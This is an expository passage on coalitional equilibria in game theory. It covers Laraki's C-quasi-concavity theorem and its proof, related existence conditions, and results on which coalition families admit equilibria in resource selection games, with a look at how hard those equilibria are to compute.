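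The two theorems look quite different. One restricts each player's payoff separately, and the other restricts what coalitions can achieve. Neither covers the families of coalitions between the two extremes.

### Laraki's condition

Laraki's condition applies to any family C of permissible coalitions:

When a coalition S in C deviates from a profile s, the players outside S keep their strategies, so the new profile has the form (t_S, s_-S). A game is C-quasi-concave if, for every s and every ε > 0, s lies outside the closed convex hull of all the profiles that coalitions in C can reach this way with a gain of at least ε for every member of the deviating coalition.

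The closed convex hull of a set contains all averages of its points, with any weights, and the limits of such averages. With finitely many players whose strategies are lists of finitely many numbers, the limits add nothing. The condition is then that no profile is an average of profiles that permissible coalitions can reach from it by profitable deviations. The theorem is:

> Suppose that every strategy set is compact and convex and every payoff is continuous. If the game is C-quasi-concave, its set of coalitional equilibria for C is non-empty and compact.

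Suppose that s is an average of profiles reached by profitable deviations. In the deviations that player i does not join, i's strategy is still s_i, so these terms cancel. So s_i is an average of the strategies that i would use in the deviations that i does join. The condition therefore fails when profitable deviations cancel out, with each participant moving one way with some partners and the opposite way with others or alone.

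If C contains only single players, the condition is ordinary quasi-concavity of each player's payoff in their own strategy. Suppose payoffs are quasi-concave and s is an average of profitable single-player deviations. Then for some player i, s_i is an average of strategies that each earn i at least g_i(s) + ε against s_-i. By quasi-concavity, s_i also earns at least g_i(s) + ε, which is impossible because it earns g_i(s). Conversely, if player i's payoff is not quasi-concave, then for some choice of the others' strategies, an average of two strategies is worse for i than either of them. The profile in which i plays that average is an average of two profitable deviations, so the condition fails.

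### Deviations that cancel

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where p and q are the probabilities that the two players cooperate, let each player cooperate with probability 1/2. Both expect 2. There are three profitable deviations:

| Who deviates | New profile (p, q) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 defects | (0, 1/2) | 1/2 for player 1 |
| Player 2 defects | (1/2, 0) | 1/2 for player 2 |
| Both cooperate | (1, 1) | 1 for each |

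The average of the three new profiles is the original profile, (1/2, 1/2), and every deviator gains at least 1/2. So the game is not C-quasi-concave when all three coalitions are permissible.

This game is C-quasi-concave for every smaller family. If only single players may deviate, they always move towards defection, so their moves cannot cancel. If only the pair may deviate, both players must cooperate more, so again the moves cannot cancel. If the pair and player 1 may deviate, the pair's moves raise q and no other permissible move lowers it, so the moves cannot cancel here either. The theorem therefore gives the right answer for every family in this game, including this last one, where player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates in equilibrium.

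The same pattern appears among the three costless Cournot firms that face a price of 1 − Q, if each can produce at most 1/3. Suppose firms 1 and 2 each produce 7/32 and firm 3 produces 8/32, so firms 1 and 2 each earn 70/1024. Either can earn 72/1024 by raising its own output to 8/32, and they can each earn 72/1024 if both cut output to 6/32. The two solo deviations and the joint one average back to the starting outputs. The condition therefore fails if the single firms and the pair {1, 2} are permissible. No equilibrium exists in that case, because the pair would deviate from the only Nash equilibrium.

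The condition holds more easily when the conflict is between blocks of players. Suppose two teams of two play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player contributes between 0 and 1, and everyone receives three times the other team's total contribution, minus their own team's total. If players may coordinate only within their team, every profitable deviation lowers one team's total and leaves the other's unchanged. Any average of such deviations has a lower overall total than the starting profile, so the deviations cannot cancel, and the theorem gives an equilibrium. If all four players may also deviate together, they can profit by raising every contribution, and the deviations can cancel again.

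### The proof

The proof is easiest to follow with finitely many players whose strategies are lists of numbers, because distances between profiles then have their usual meaning.

For a fixed ε > 0, the preference correspondence A maps each profile s to the set A(s) of profiles that some permissible coalition can reach from s with every member gaining more than ε. Laraki treats the profiles in A(s) as "better" than s. The aim is to find a profile s for which A(s) is empty.

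A theorem by Hugo Sonnenschein shows that such profiles exist for many preferences, even cyclic ones. But it requires that, whenever A(s) is not empty, some fixed profile belongs to A(s′) for every s′ close enough to s. Deviations generally fail this requirement. Suppose player 1 gains by switching from s_1 to t_1, which leads to (t_1, s_2). If player 2's strategy shifts slightly to s_2′, player 1 can no longer reach (t_1, s_2), only the nearby profile (t_1, s_2′). So a small change in s may remove every member of A(s), but there will still be a new member close to each old one. This weaker property is called lower hemicontinuity.

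When only single players can deviate, one can avoid the problem by recording only the strategy t_1 and treating each player's preference separately. A theorem by David Gale and Andreu Mas-Colell then applies. This separation is not possible when players belong to several coalitions, so Laraki proves a new fixed-point theorem.

The new theorem requires a distance δ > 0 such that every profile s is at least δ away from every average of points in A(s). C-quasi-concavity guarantees that such a δ exists. Otherwise, some sequence of profiles would come arbitrarily close to averages of their own profitable deviations. Each average needs only a bounded number of deviations, and there are finitely many coalitions, so there is a subsequence in which the same coalitions deviate and the profiles, strategies and weights all converge. By continuity, the limit profile would be exactly an average of deviations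 with gains of at least ε, which C-quasi-concavity rules out.

This step is why ε is needed. Near an equilibrium, a player can often gain a tiny amount by a tiny move, and the resulting profile can be arbitrarily close to the starting one. Ignoring gains of ε or less excludes these moves.

For each profile x, let F(x) be the set of profiles s for which A(s) has no point within distance δ of x. Lower hemicontinuity makes F(x) closed. Ky Fan's lemma, which extends one by Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz, shows that all the sets F(x) have a point in common if, for every finite list of profiles x_1, …, x_k, each weighted average of the list belongs to at least one of F(x_1), …, F(x_k).

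Suppose some average y belonged to none of the sets. Then each x_j would lie within δ of a point in A(y). Averaging those points with the same weights would give a point within δ of y, which contradicts the separation. So the sets have a common point s_ε. No point of A(s_ε) lies within δ of any profile, so A(s_ε) must be empty.

At s_ε, no permissible coalition can raise every member's payoff by more than ε. Because the set of profiles is compact, some sequence of these profiles converges to a profile s as ε shrinks to zero. If a permissible coalition could deviate profitably from s, each member would gain at least some fixed positive amount. By continuity, the same deviation would give them nearly the same gain at profiles s_ε close to s, and this gain would exceed ε once ε was small enough. That contradicts the bound at s_ε, so s is a coalitional equilibrium.

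In the 2009 version, Laraki assumed only that no profile lies in the closed convex hull of its own better set, and derived the separation δ by a limit argument for all such preferences. That argument can fail because the better set may vanish at the limit. For example, if A(x) contains only 0 for every x in (0, 1] and A(0) is empty, the preference meets the 2009 assumptions, but x can be arbitrarily close to 0, so no δ works. The 2014 version assumes the separation in the general theorem and proves it for games, where gains of at least ε survive in the limit. The correction does not change the result for games with finitely many players.

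Laraki also states the theorem for infinitely many players, but that version needs a further restriction. Suppose players 1, 2, 3, … each choose a number x_i from 0 to 1, with payoffs (3x_{i+1} − x_i)/i. Each does best alone by choosing 0, but everyone gains if all switch from 0 to 1. If single players and the group of all players are permissible coalitions, no equilibrium exists. Yet the game is C-quasi-concave, because the gains shrink towards zero along the list of players, so the whole group can never give every member a gain of at least ε. The last step of the proof works if every permissible coalition is finite, since the smallest gain among its members is then positive.

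### The link with balancedness

Laraki's lemma linking the two conditions uses a variant of balancedness. Suppose each coalition in a balanced family deviates from a profile s, where the same coalition may appear more than once with different strategies. Suppose also that every member i of each coalition gets at least α_i from its deviation, and that somebody gets more. In the combined profile, each player uses the weighted average of their strategies in these deviations. The game is quasi-balanced if the combined profile never gives every player exactly α_i. By the lemma, when strategies are lists of finitely many numbers, a quasi-balanced game is C-quasi-concave for every family C.

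The proof pairs each coalition with its complement. Suppose s is an average, with weights w_1, …, w_K, of profiles reached by profitable deviations of the coalitions S_1, …, S_K. Add the complement of each S_k to the family, with the same weight w_k, and let its members keep their strategies in s. If S_k contains everybody, there is no complement to add. For each k, every player belongs either to S_k or to its complement, so the weights of the coalitions containing any given player add to w_1 + … + w_K = 1, and the enlarged family is balanced.

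In the combined profile, player i plays the weighted average of the new strategy from each deviation that i joins and s_i for each one that i does not join. This average is s_i because s is the average of the profiles reached, so the combined profile is s itself. Let α_i = g_i(s). The members of each S_k get more than α_i and the members of each complement get exactly α_i, so in a quasi-balanced game the combined profile could not give every player i exactly α_i. But s gives every player i exactly α_i, so no profile can be such an average.

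Laraki's own definitions of balanced and quasi-balanced games are much stricter than the one above, because they let each coalition choose the outsiders' strategies as well as its own. With two or more players, they hold only if nobody's payoff depends on what anyone else does. For quasi-balanced games, suppose player 1 would get more than at s if the others changed their strategies. Take the family of single players, each with a weight of 1. Match player 1 with the profile in which the others have changed, and match everyone else with s. Player 1 gets more than at s and the rest get the same, but the combined profile is s, so the game is not quasi-balanced. The lemma also holds for the weaker definition, because outsiders keep to s throughout its proof.

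The lemma does not recover Ichiishi's theorem. Ichiishi's balancedness condition applies only when every coalition in the family gives each member i more than α_i, but in the pairing argument each member i of a complement gets exactly α_i. Laraki expects that quasi-balanced games can approximate every balanced game, but does not prove it. The 2009 paper therefore says that quasi-concavity "almost extends" the balancedness condition.

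Balancedness also excludes some games that Laraki's condition covers, such as matching pennies. In that game, only single players can gain by deviating, and each player's payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so the game is C-quasi-concave for every family and the theorem implies that it has a strong equilibrium. The game is not balanced because, when both players show heads, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 could get 1 by switching to tails, but no profile gives both players more than 0.

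Laraki concludes that quasi-concavity and balancedness are "two sides of the same coin". This is true of the proof, since one argument covers every family of coalitions. When only single players can deviate, the theorem contains Glicksberg's exactly. For strong equilibrium, where any coalition can deviate, it overlaps with Ichiishi's theorem but does not replace it. Its clearest advantage is in the cases between these extremes. Laraki notes that one could derive a balancedness condition for blocks of players from Ichiishi's model, but C-quasi-concavity applies to any list of coalitions, including overlapping ones.

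### How demanding the condition is

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can fail even in simple games. Suppose two people each choose between two cafés and get 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not. Meeting at either café is a strong equilibrium, because nobody can get more than 1. If each instead chooses at random with equal probabilities, both expect 1/2. The pair can then gain by agreeing on either café, and the average of these two deviations is the starting profile, so the condition fails for every family that contains the pair.

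The trouble here arises because there are two good outcomes with worse ones between them. Nash's example, where both players get 1 only if both choose their first strategies, has one good outcome. If they choose those strategies with probabilities p and q, each gets an expected payoff of pq. The profiles with pq above a given number form a convex set, so no average of improvements can return to the starting point, and the condition holds for every family.

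The condition is easier to check when each coalition's set of profitable deviations is convex, as it is here. If a coalition has several deviations, one can replace them with their average, so only one deviation per coalition needs to be considered.

Braggion and colleagues showed that in almost every finite game where players can mix strategies, an equilibrium that is stable against single players and pairs must be pure. So if the family includes all single players and pairs, finite games whose Nash equilibria are all mixed almost never meet Laraki's condition.

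The theorem also requires continuous payoffs, so it does not apply to the vote on dividing a dollar, where a tiny change in one proposal can break a majority. That game does have equilibria for some lists of coalitions, such as when only {1, 2} and the individual players may deviate, but the theorem cannot be used to prove this.

Economists who want a solution to exist under milder assumptions can use a different solution concept instead. *Doubly Strong Equilibrium* (Scalzo, 2020) notes that the α-core, where a coalition deviates only if it gains no matter what outsiders do, is non-empty under less restrictive conditions than the set of strong equilibria. The Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, has a non-empty α-core but no strong equilibrium.

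### Nessah and Tian's condition

Nessah and Tian (2009), in *On the Existence of Strong Nash Equilibria*, assume concave payoffs and one further condition, coalition consistency. This condition requires fixed weights for the members of each coalition such that, for every profile s, a single profile z is a best reply for all coalitions at once. For each coalition S, the strategies z_S must maximise the weighted sum of the members' payoffs while the outsiders keep to s_-S.

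Given this condition, the same kind of argument works as for Nash equilibrium. Concavity makes the set of common best replies convex, and Kakutani's theorem then gives a profile that is a common best reply to itself. At that profile, no coalition can make all its members better off, because doing so would raise their weighted sum.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's best reply is to defect, whatever the other does, so z must be mutual defection. For mutual defection to maximise the pair's weighted sum, player 1's weight would have to be at least three times player 2's, and player 2's at least three times player 1's, which is impossible if both weights are positive.

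Scalzo quotes an example from Nessah and Tian in which a strong equilibrium does exist. Two players choose numbers x_1 and x_2 from −1 to 1, with payoffs

g_1 = 3x_1 − x_2² + 4x_2 and g_2 = −x_1² + x_1 − 2x_2.

Acting alone, player 1 always chooses 1 and player 2 always chooses −1. The profile (1, −1) maximises the pair's weighted sum of payoffs exactly when player 2's weight is three times player 1's. So coalition consistency holds, and (1, −1) is a strong equilibrium with payoffs of −2 and 2.

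Laraki's condition holds here too. Single players gain only by raising x_1 or lowering x_2. To cancel these moves, the pair would need a profitable deviation that lowers x_1 by some amount c, raises x_2 by some amount b, or does both. Changing only one number hurts the player who chooses it. If both change, player 1 gains only if c is less than 2b, and player 2 gains only if c is more than 2b, so they cannot both gain.

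Neither condition implies the other. For a game that meets only Nessah and Tian's, let x and y lie between 0 and 1, with payoffs g_1 = −5x − 2(x − y)² for the player who chooses x and g_2 = 10x − 3y for the player who chooses y. Both payoffs are concave, and each player alone always chooses 0. If player 1's weight is twice player 2's, (0, 0) also maximises the pair's weighted sum, so it is a common best reply to every profile. But Laraki's condition fails at (0.9, 0.15):

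| Who deviates | New profile (x, y) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (0.85, 0.15) | 0.395 for player 1 |
| Player 2 | (0.9, 0) | 0.45 for player 2 |
| Both | (0.95, 0.3) | 0.03 for player 1, 0.05 for player 2 |

The three new profiles average to (0.9, 0.15). The pair's deviation moves them further from the strong equilibrium at (0, 0), and it is profitable only because the starting profile is so bad for player 1. Laraki's condition must hold at every profile, including ones nobody would expect to see, while coalition consistency concerns only best replies.

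Laraki's condition can hold even when payoffs are not concave. Suppose two players do not affect each other, and each gets the cube of a number they choose from −1 to 1. Every profitable deviation raises its members' numbers, so the condition holds. Laraki's condition depends only on which deviations are profitable for whom. When there are finitely many players and their strategies are lists of numbers, rescaling a player's payoffs by a continuous increasing function does not affect the condition. Such rescaling does not change the strong equilibria either. Concavity and weighted sums depend on the scale of the payoffs, so rescaling can change whether Nessah and Tian's condition holds without changing the equilibria.

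Nessah and Tian's condition is often easier to use, because finding best replies is a standard calculation. They also give a necessary and sufficient condition and a procedure for computing strong equilibria, and they apply their results to cross-border environmental damage and to a simple oligopoly. This oligopoly must differ from the three-firm market above, which has no strong equilibrium and so cannot satisfy any sufficient condition.

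Checking whether a given profile is a strong equilibrium requires less than proving that one exists. *Applications of Variational Analysis to Strong Nash Equilibria* (2025) shows that in two-player games with concave, differentiable payoffs, a profile is a strong equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium and maximises some weighted sum of the two payoffs. The weights can differ from profile to profile. For any number of players, the paper gives a sufficient test: every coalition must contain someone who could not gain from any joint deviation by that coalition. The test is not necessary, since the profile (1, −1) in Nessah and Tian's example is a strong equilibrium but fails it, because the pair could raise either player's payoff at the other's expense. The paper's introduction states that there are still no general results on when strong equilibria exist.

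### Berge equilibrium

Laraki's proof also works for the test associated with Claude Berge, in which a coalition may deviate if at least one member gains. The only change is to define A(s) as the set of profiles that a permissible coalition can reach with a gain of more than ε for some member. An equilibrium then exists if no profile is an average of deviations that each help at least one deviator by at least ε.

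Far fewer games meet this condition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with only the pair permissible, suppose each player again cooperates with probability 1/2. The pair can move to the profile where only player 1 defects, which helps player 1, or to the one where only player 2 defects, which helps player 2. The average of these two profiles is the starting profile, so the condition fails, and the game has no equilibrium.

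Berge permits only coalitions of all the players but one. With two players, these are the single players, so the equilibria are the Nash equilibria. With three players, they are the pairs, and each player's payoff must be the highest the player could get with the full help of any one other player. This is possible when the players' interests coincide. If all players receive the same payoff and it is quasi-concave in the whole profile, all improvements on a given profile lie in one convex set that excludes that profile, so the condition holds.

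If the group of all players may deviate under Berge's test, an equilibrium must give every player their highest payoff in the game. Scalzo calls such a profile a doubly strong equilibrium and proves that one exists under conditions that don't require continuous payoffs. The main condition, uniform quasi-concavity, is close to Laraki's for this case. It requires that no profile be an average of profiles that are each better for somebody. In Scalzo's example, two people bid for a facility. The higher bidder gets it, and both get it if their bids are equal and positive. Payoffs jump when one bid overtakes the other, but any pair of equal positive bids gives both players their highest payoff.

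Game theorists also use Berge's name for a different concept, the Berge–Zhukovskii equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the other players cannot raise any player's payoff by changing their strategies while that player's own strategy stays fixed. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies, because a player who cooperates gets 3 if the other cooperates and 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection does not, because either player could raise the other's payoff from 1 to 4 by cooperating.

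## Congestion games: which families leave an equilibrium, and how hard it is to find

Laraki's theorem needs convex strategy sets and continuous payoffs, so it does not cover games in which players must choose outright among a few separate options. To learn which families of coalitions can be allowed to deviate in such games while an equilibrium still exists, researchers usually study resource selection games, where, for example, drivers choose a road or programs choose a server.

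### Resource selection games

A resource selection game has n players and m resources. Each player picks one resource, and if q players pick resource j, each of them has cost f_j(q), which rises with q. Players try to minimise their own costs and do not randomise. These games are a simple kind of congestion game, a class Rosenthal introduced in 1973 in which a player may use several resources at once.

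A resource selection game always has a Nash equilibrium. For each resource j with q users, compute the sum f_j(1) + f_j(2) + … + f_j(q), then add these sums over all resources. When one player switches resources, this total changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. A profile with the lowest possible total is a Nash equilibrium, because any switch that lowered a player's cost would also lower the total.

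Under the strict test, where every member of a deviating coalition must gain, a strong equilibrium always exists. In *Structured Coalitions in Resource Selection Games*, Feldman and Tennenholtz (2010) credit Holzman and Law-Yone (1997) with proving this. Hoefer and colleagues note that the Nash and strong equilibria are the same under this test.

To see why, suppose a coalition deviates from a Nash equilibrium and every member gains. If some resource ends up with more users than before, a member must have moved there. That member's cost is now at least what it would have been had it moved there alone, and a move alone would not have lowered its cost, so it has not gained. Therefore no resource gains users, and since the number of players is fixed, none loses any. The members have only traded places, so the sum of their costs is unchanged and they cannot all have gained.

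If single players may deviate, the coalitional equilibria are therefore the Nash equilibria, whichever other coalitions may also deviate. In *Cascading to Equilibrium*, Gonczarowski (2014) finds that Nash and strong equilibria also coincide when there is a continuum of players, each too small to affect costs.

Under the weak test, where a group may deviate if no member loses and at least one gains, an equilibrium may not exist. In an example from Feldman and Tennenholtz, three players choose between two identical resources that cost each user 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether there are one, two or three users. At any Nash equilibrium, two players share a resource at a cost of 2 each, while the third has a cost of 1. If one of the two joins the third player, the mover's cost stays at 2 and the former partner's falls to 1, so the game has no super-strong equilibrium, even if only single players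 and pairs may deviate.

Here the move lowers only the partner's cost, but both players can benefit if they may randomise. If each moves independently with probability 1/4, each has an expected cost of 1.875 instead of 2, so the pair passes even the strict test.

The two tests agree in some other games with shared facilities. In *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games* (Hoefer, 2010), players choose how much to pay towards facilities they need. Any coalition that can cut its total bill can also rearrange the payments so that every member who was paying pays less. In a resource selection game, by contrast, one player cannot take over part of another's cost.

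### How a coalition exploits a tie

The known results on families of coalitions use the weak test. Their proofs rely on a description of Nash equilibrium from Anshelevich, Caskurlu and Hate (2013), *Partition equilibrium always exists in resource selection games*. A resource is "full" if its users have the highest cost of any player, and "one short" if one more user would raise its cost to exactly that level. On any other resource, one more user would raise the cost above that level.

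If no resource is one short, every Nash equilibrium is super-strong. Larger coalitions therefore matter only when costs on different resources tie exactly, which is unlikely on roads of different lengths but common among identical servers.

A coalition can use a tie in two ways:

- *Making room.* Two members share a full resource, and no member uses some resource that is one short. One of the two moves there and pays the same as before, and the other now pays less.
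- *Trading places.* If k members already use the resource that is one short, a newcomer would raise their costs. Instead, those k members swap places with k + 1 members from a full resource, so the full resource becomes one short and the other becomes full. The k + 1 pay what they paid before. The swap is profitable if the k members pay less in their new place, or if they pay the same and another member, who stayed on the resource that used to be full, now pays less.

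To prevent both moves, an equilibrium must not concentrate any permissible coalition on the full resources. Whether one profile can avoid this for every coalition at once depends on how the coalitions overlap.

### The results family by family

In the table, "yes" means that every game of that kind has a pure-strategy equilibrium under the weak test, and "no" means that at least one has none. The first four rows come from Caskurlu and colleagues, who combine their own results with earlier ones.

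| Permissible coalitions | Any resources | Two resources | Identical resources | Two identical resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of a partition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laminar | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contiguous | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Centralized | No | No | No | No |
| All single players and pairs | No | No | No | No |
| Cliques that spare their neighbours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

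**Partitions.** Feldman and Tennenholtz proved that a resource selection game has a partition equilibrium if its resources are identical, if it has only two resources, or if no block has more than two players. Their proofs mainly work by spreading each block's members over the resources as evenly as possible. Anshelevich and colleagues then proved that every resource selection game has a profile that is both a partition equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium.

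Their theorem also covers Laraki's blocks, whose subsets may deviate too, provided no block has more than two members. It cannot extend to larger blocks, because a block of three contains all the pairs in the three-player example. Feldman and Tennenholtz report that if players can make side payments to one another and blocks have more than two players, an equilibrium may not exist even with two identical resources.

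**Cliques that spare their neighbours.** Hoefer and colleagues prove a more general result more simply. Starting from any Nash equilibrium, they move one player at a time from a full resource to one that is one player short of full. A player moves if it will have fewer network neighbours on the new resource, or if it will have the same number and the resource it leaves will then cost less than the new one did before the move.

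Every such move lowers a potential function that gives a large weight to the number of neighbours who share a resource and a small weight to the sum of the resources' costs. The process must therefore stop, and it takes a number of steps polynomial in the size of the game. Every profile it reaches is a Nash equilibrium, and Hoefer and colleagues show that the last is also a considerate equilibrium. If the network consists of separate cliques, this result is the partition theorem.

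The players may not find such an equilibrium by themselves. Hoefer and colleagues construct a game with 266 players and 95 identical resources in which cliques can keep making considerate moves forever. If the resources are identical and the cliques are separate, however, every sequence of moves by whole blocks ends.

**Laminar families.** With two resources, the aim is to split every coalition in the hierarchy almost evenly between them. Caskurlu and colleagues prove that one can always colour the players black and white so that the numbers of each colour differ by at most one in every coalition. Their proof starts with any even colouring of the whole group and works down the hierarchy. If a department has too many black players, another part of the same faculty must have more white players than black. Swapping the colours of a black player in the department and a white player in the other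 part makes the department more even and leaves the faculty's totals unchanged. When the two resources have different costs at one user short of full, the colouring is not enough, so the proof improves the profile step by step.

Anshelevich and colleagues conjectured that a laminar equilibrium always exists, but Caskurlu and colleagues found a counterexample with 14,052 players and 2,001 resources. One large resource is full with 53 users, 1,000 medium ones are full with 8 each, and 1,000 small ones are full with 7 each. When each is one user short of full, the large resource costs more than a medium one, which costs more than a small one. The permissible coalitions are the single players, six blocks of 2,342 players, and the group of all players.

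At every Nash equilibrium of this game, 1,000 resources are full. The group of all players can improve on the profile unless the large resource is one short and at least 993 of the full resources are small. Those 993 resources have 6,951 users, so some block has at least 1,159 members on full small resources, and two of them must share one because there are only 1,000 small resources. At least 994 of the large and medium resources are one short, and the block needs at least two members on each of these to keep the two who share from making room or trading places. The block would therefore need at least 1,988 + 1,159 = 3,147 members, but it has only 2,342.

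The example shows that some games have no profile that is at once Pareto efficient, a Nash equilibrium and a partition equilibrium. Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020), in *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion*, prove that such a profile exists if all resources have the same increasing cost function, even when each player can use only some of them.

For contiguous families with identical resources, we can find an equilibrium by assigning players in their order on the line to resources 1, 2, …, m, then 1, 2, …, m again, until everyone has a place. For any unbroken stretch of players, the numbers assigned to any two resources then differ by at most one, which rules out both making room and trading places. Every laminar family is contiguous, so the same method works for laminar families.

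### Two small failures

With two different resources, a contiguous family may have no equilibrium. Caskurlu and colleagues give an example with six players and these costs per user:

| Number of users | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Resource A** | 1 | 2 | 4 | more than 4 |
| **Resource B** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The permissible coalitions are the single players, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. A has two or three users at a Nash equilibrium.

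*A has two users and B has four.* Each user of A has cost 2 and each user of B has cost 4. The two users of A belong to at most two of the three pairs, so some pair is entirely on B. If one member of that pair moves to A, the mover's cost stays at 4 and the partner's falls to 3.

*Each resource has three users.* Each user of A has cost 4 and each user of B has cost 3. If a pair is entirely on A, one member can move to B and still have cost 4, while the partner's cost falls to 2. So each pair must have one member on each resource. If player 3 is on A, then {1, 2, 3} has two members on A and one on B, and all three can switch. The two who move to B still have cost 4, and the cost of the one who moves to A falls from 3 to 2. If player 4 is on A instead, {4, 5, 6} can do the same.

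Without the three pairs, this game has an equilibrium in which players 1 and 4 use A and the rest use B. Each group of three then has a member on A, who has a cost of 2 and would be worse off after any change that helped the others. Çaşkurlu, Ekici and Kızılkaya (2020), in *On efficient computation of equilibrium under social coalition structures*, prove more generally that, with two resources, a contiguous family has an equilibrium if none of its coalitions has exactly two members.

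Centralized families can fail to leave an equilibrium even when the two resources are identical. Suppose player 1 is at (0, 0), player 2 at (1, 0), player 3 at (3, 1), player 4 at (4, 0) and player 5 at (3, −1). Circles centred on players can pick out the coalitions {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {4, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. At a Nash equilibrium, three players share one resource and two share the other. If player 1 were one of the two, {2, 3, 4, 5} would have three members on the fuller resource and one on the other. Two of the three could swap places with the one, which would help the third and hurt no one in the coalition. The same argument with {1, 2, 3, 5} applies to player 4. Players 1 and 4 must therefore both be on the fuller resource, along with player 2, 3 or 5, so that resource contains {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {4, 5}. One member of that pair can switch resources at no loss, which leaves the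 other member better off.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

When the family has no special structure, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists can be hard. Çaşkurlu and colleagues prove that the question is NP-hard for two identical resources when all the permissible coalitions are pairs. With 2k + 1 players, each can be drawn as a point, and each permissible pair as a line between two points. A pair can gain only if both its members are on the more crowded resource. An equilibrium therefore exists exactly when some set of at most k points touches every line, because those players can take the less crowded resource. Deciding whether such a set exists is a known NP-hard problem.

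With three players, k is 1. If all three pairs are permissible, no single player belongs to every pair, so the game has no equilibrium. If only {1, 2} and {2, 3} are permissible, player 2 belongs to both, so there is an equilibrium with player 2 alone on one resource.

Çaşkurlu and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for finding an equilibrium in games with two resources when the family is laminar, or when it is contiguous and contains no pairs. The colouring proof had implied only an exponential-time method for the laminar case.

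### Counting the coalitions that could deviate

When no profile is stable against every permissible coalition, some profiles may still be more stable than others. Feldman and colleagues give each profile a stability score, which lists how many single players, pairs, groups of three and so on have a profitable deviation. They compare two scores at the first place where they differ and rank the profile with the lower number there as more stable. The comparison starts with the smallest coalitions on the ground that they form more easily.

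Their example is again the two-round game with six players and four identical resources, where a player's cost in a round is the number of users on its resource. In the first round, players 1 and 2 share a resource, players 3 and 4 share another, and players 5 and 6 are alone. The second round can then vary. Under the strict test, the scores are:

| Who shares in the second round | Pairs that can gain | What else can happen |
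|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 2 | Either pair can act alone |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0 | Players 1 to 4 can gain as a group |
| 1 with 5, 2 with 6 | 0 | Nobody can gain, so this is a strong equilibrium |

In the first row, players 1 and 2 each have a total cost of 4 over the two rounds. If player 1 moves to an uncrowded resource in the first round and player 2 does so in the second, each player's total falls to 3. An assignment should therefore avoid putting the same players together twice. In larger two-round games with convex costs, Feldman and colleagues find that the worst Nash equilibrium can leave on the order of n²/m pairs that could gain by deviating together, while the best often leaves none.

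Their main application is the sale of advertising slots on search pages. The generalised second-price auction and the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction have equilibria with the same outcome, but under reasonable conditions far fewer coalitions can gain by deviating from the equilibrium in the generalised second-price auction. This difference does not appear when only deviations by single players are considered.

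A score that counts how many coalitions could gain doesn't measure how much they would gain or whether their members could meet. It ranks a profile where one pair could gain a lot above a profile where two pairs could gain very little.

### Making the largest gain as small as possible

Liu and colleagues measure the size of the gain instead. They treat the family of permissible coalitions as part of the game, like the players and payoffs, and look for a correlated strategy π, which draws a whole profile s at random. For each permissible coalition S and joint action t_S, they compute the average expected gain of its members,

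(1/|S|) × the sum over i in S of the expected value of g_i(t_S, s_-S) − g_i(s).

The coalition must choose t_S before it learns the profile drawn from π. A minimum average-strong equilibrium (MASE) is a strategy π that minimizes the largest average gain over all permissible coalitions and their joint actions. One always exists, because the largest average gain varies continuously with π.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and 0, if the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, they gain p and q respectively by always defecting. Moving together to mutual cooperation gains them an average of 2 − p − q each. The largest of these three gains is smallest when p = q = 2/3, where all three equal 2/3.

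In the three-player resource game, the two players who share a resource in a pure Nash equilibrium can gain 1/2 per player on average by splitting up. Drawing at random which player is alone, and on which resource, reduces the largest average gain for any pair to 1/6. No distribution over the players' choices does better. The three players' total cost is always at least 5, and each player belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' total costs add up to at least 10 and some pair has a total cost of at least 10/3. That pair can reduce its total cost to 3 by splitting up, wherever the third player is, which is an average gain of at least 1/6 per player.

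The MASE is a compromise among possible deviations, and some coalition may still want to deviate from it. Averaging members' gains also does not suit drivers or others who cannot easily compensate one another. But Liu and colleagues have a computational reason for averaging. They prove that minimising the gain of the member who gains least, the equivalent of Aumann's strict test, is NP-hard even to approximate in small games.

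For the average, they set up a two-player zero-sum game in which a "correlator" picks profiles and a "deviator" picks a coalition and its joint action. In each round, both choose the best reply to the other's past choices, with some random noise added. The average of the correlator's choices approaches a MASE, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Neither player has to store a probability for every profile, and the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of players.

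The remaining difficulty is computing each best reply. Liu and colleagues draw a graph that links two players whenever both affect some player's payoff. They divide the graph into small overlapping groups of players, solve each group separately and join the solutions where the groups overlap. The running time grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from a tree, and they prove under a standard assumption that no method can avoid this exponential growth. Even when only single players may deviate, computing an approximate MASE is NP-hard in general.

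The method therefore works well when each player affects only a few others and the list of coalitions is short, since the running time also grows with the length of the list. In resource selection games, any player can crowd any other, so the graph links every pair of players and has the largest possible treewidth.

Liu and colleagues compare the MASE with standard learning algorithms, in which players repeatedly adjust to one another's past play. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. The learning algorithms end at mutual defection, for a total payoff of 0.4. In the MASE, one player chosen at random cooperates while the other defects, which raises the total to 1.0, but each player can gain 0.1 by defecting. In Stag Hunt, which has a good and a bad Nash equilibrium, the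 learning algorithms end at the bad one and the MASE gives the good one.

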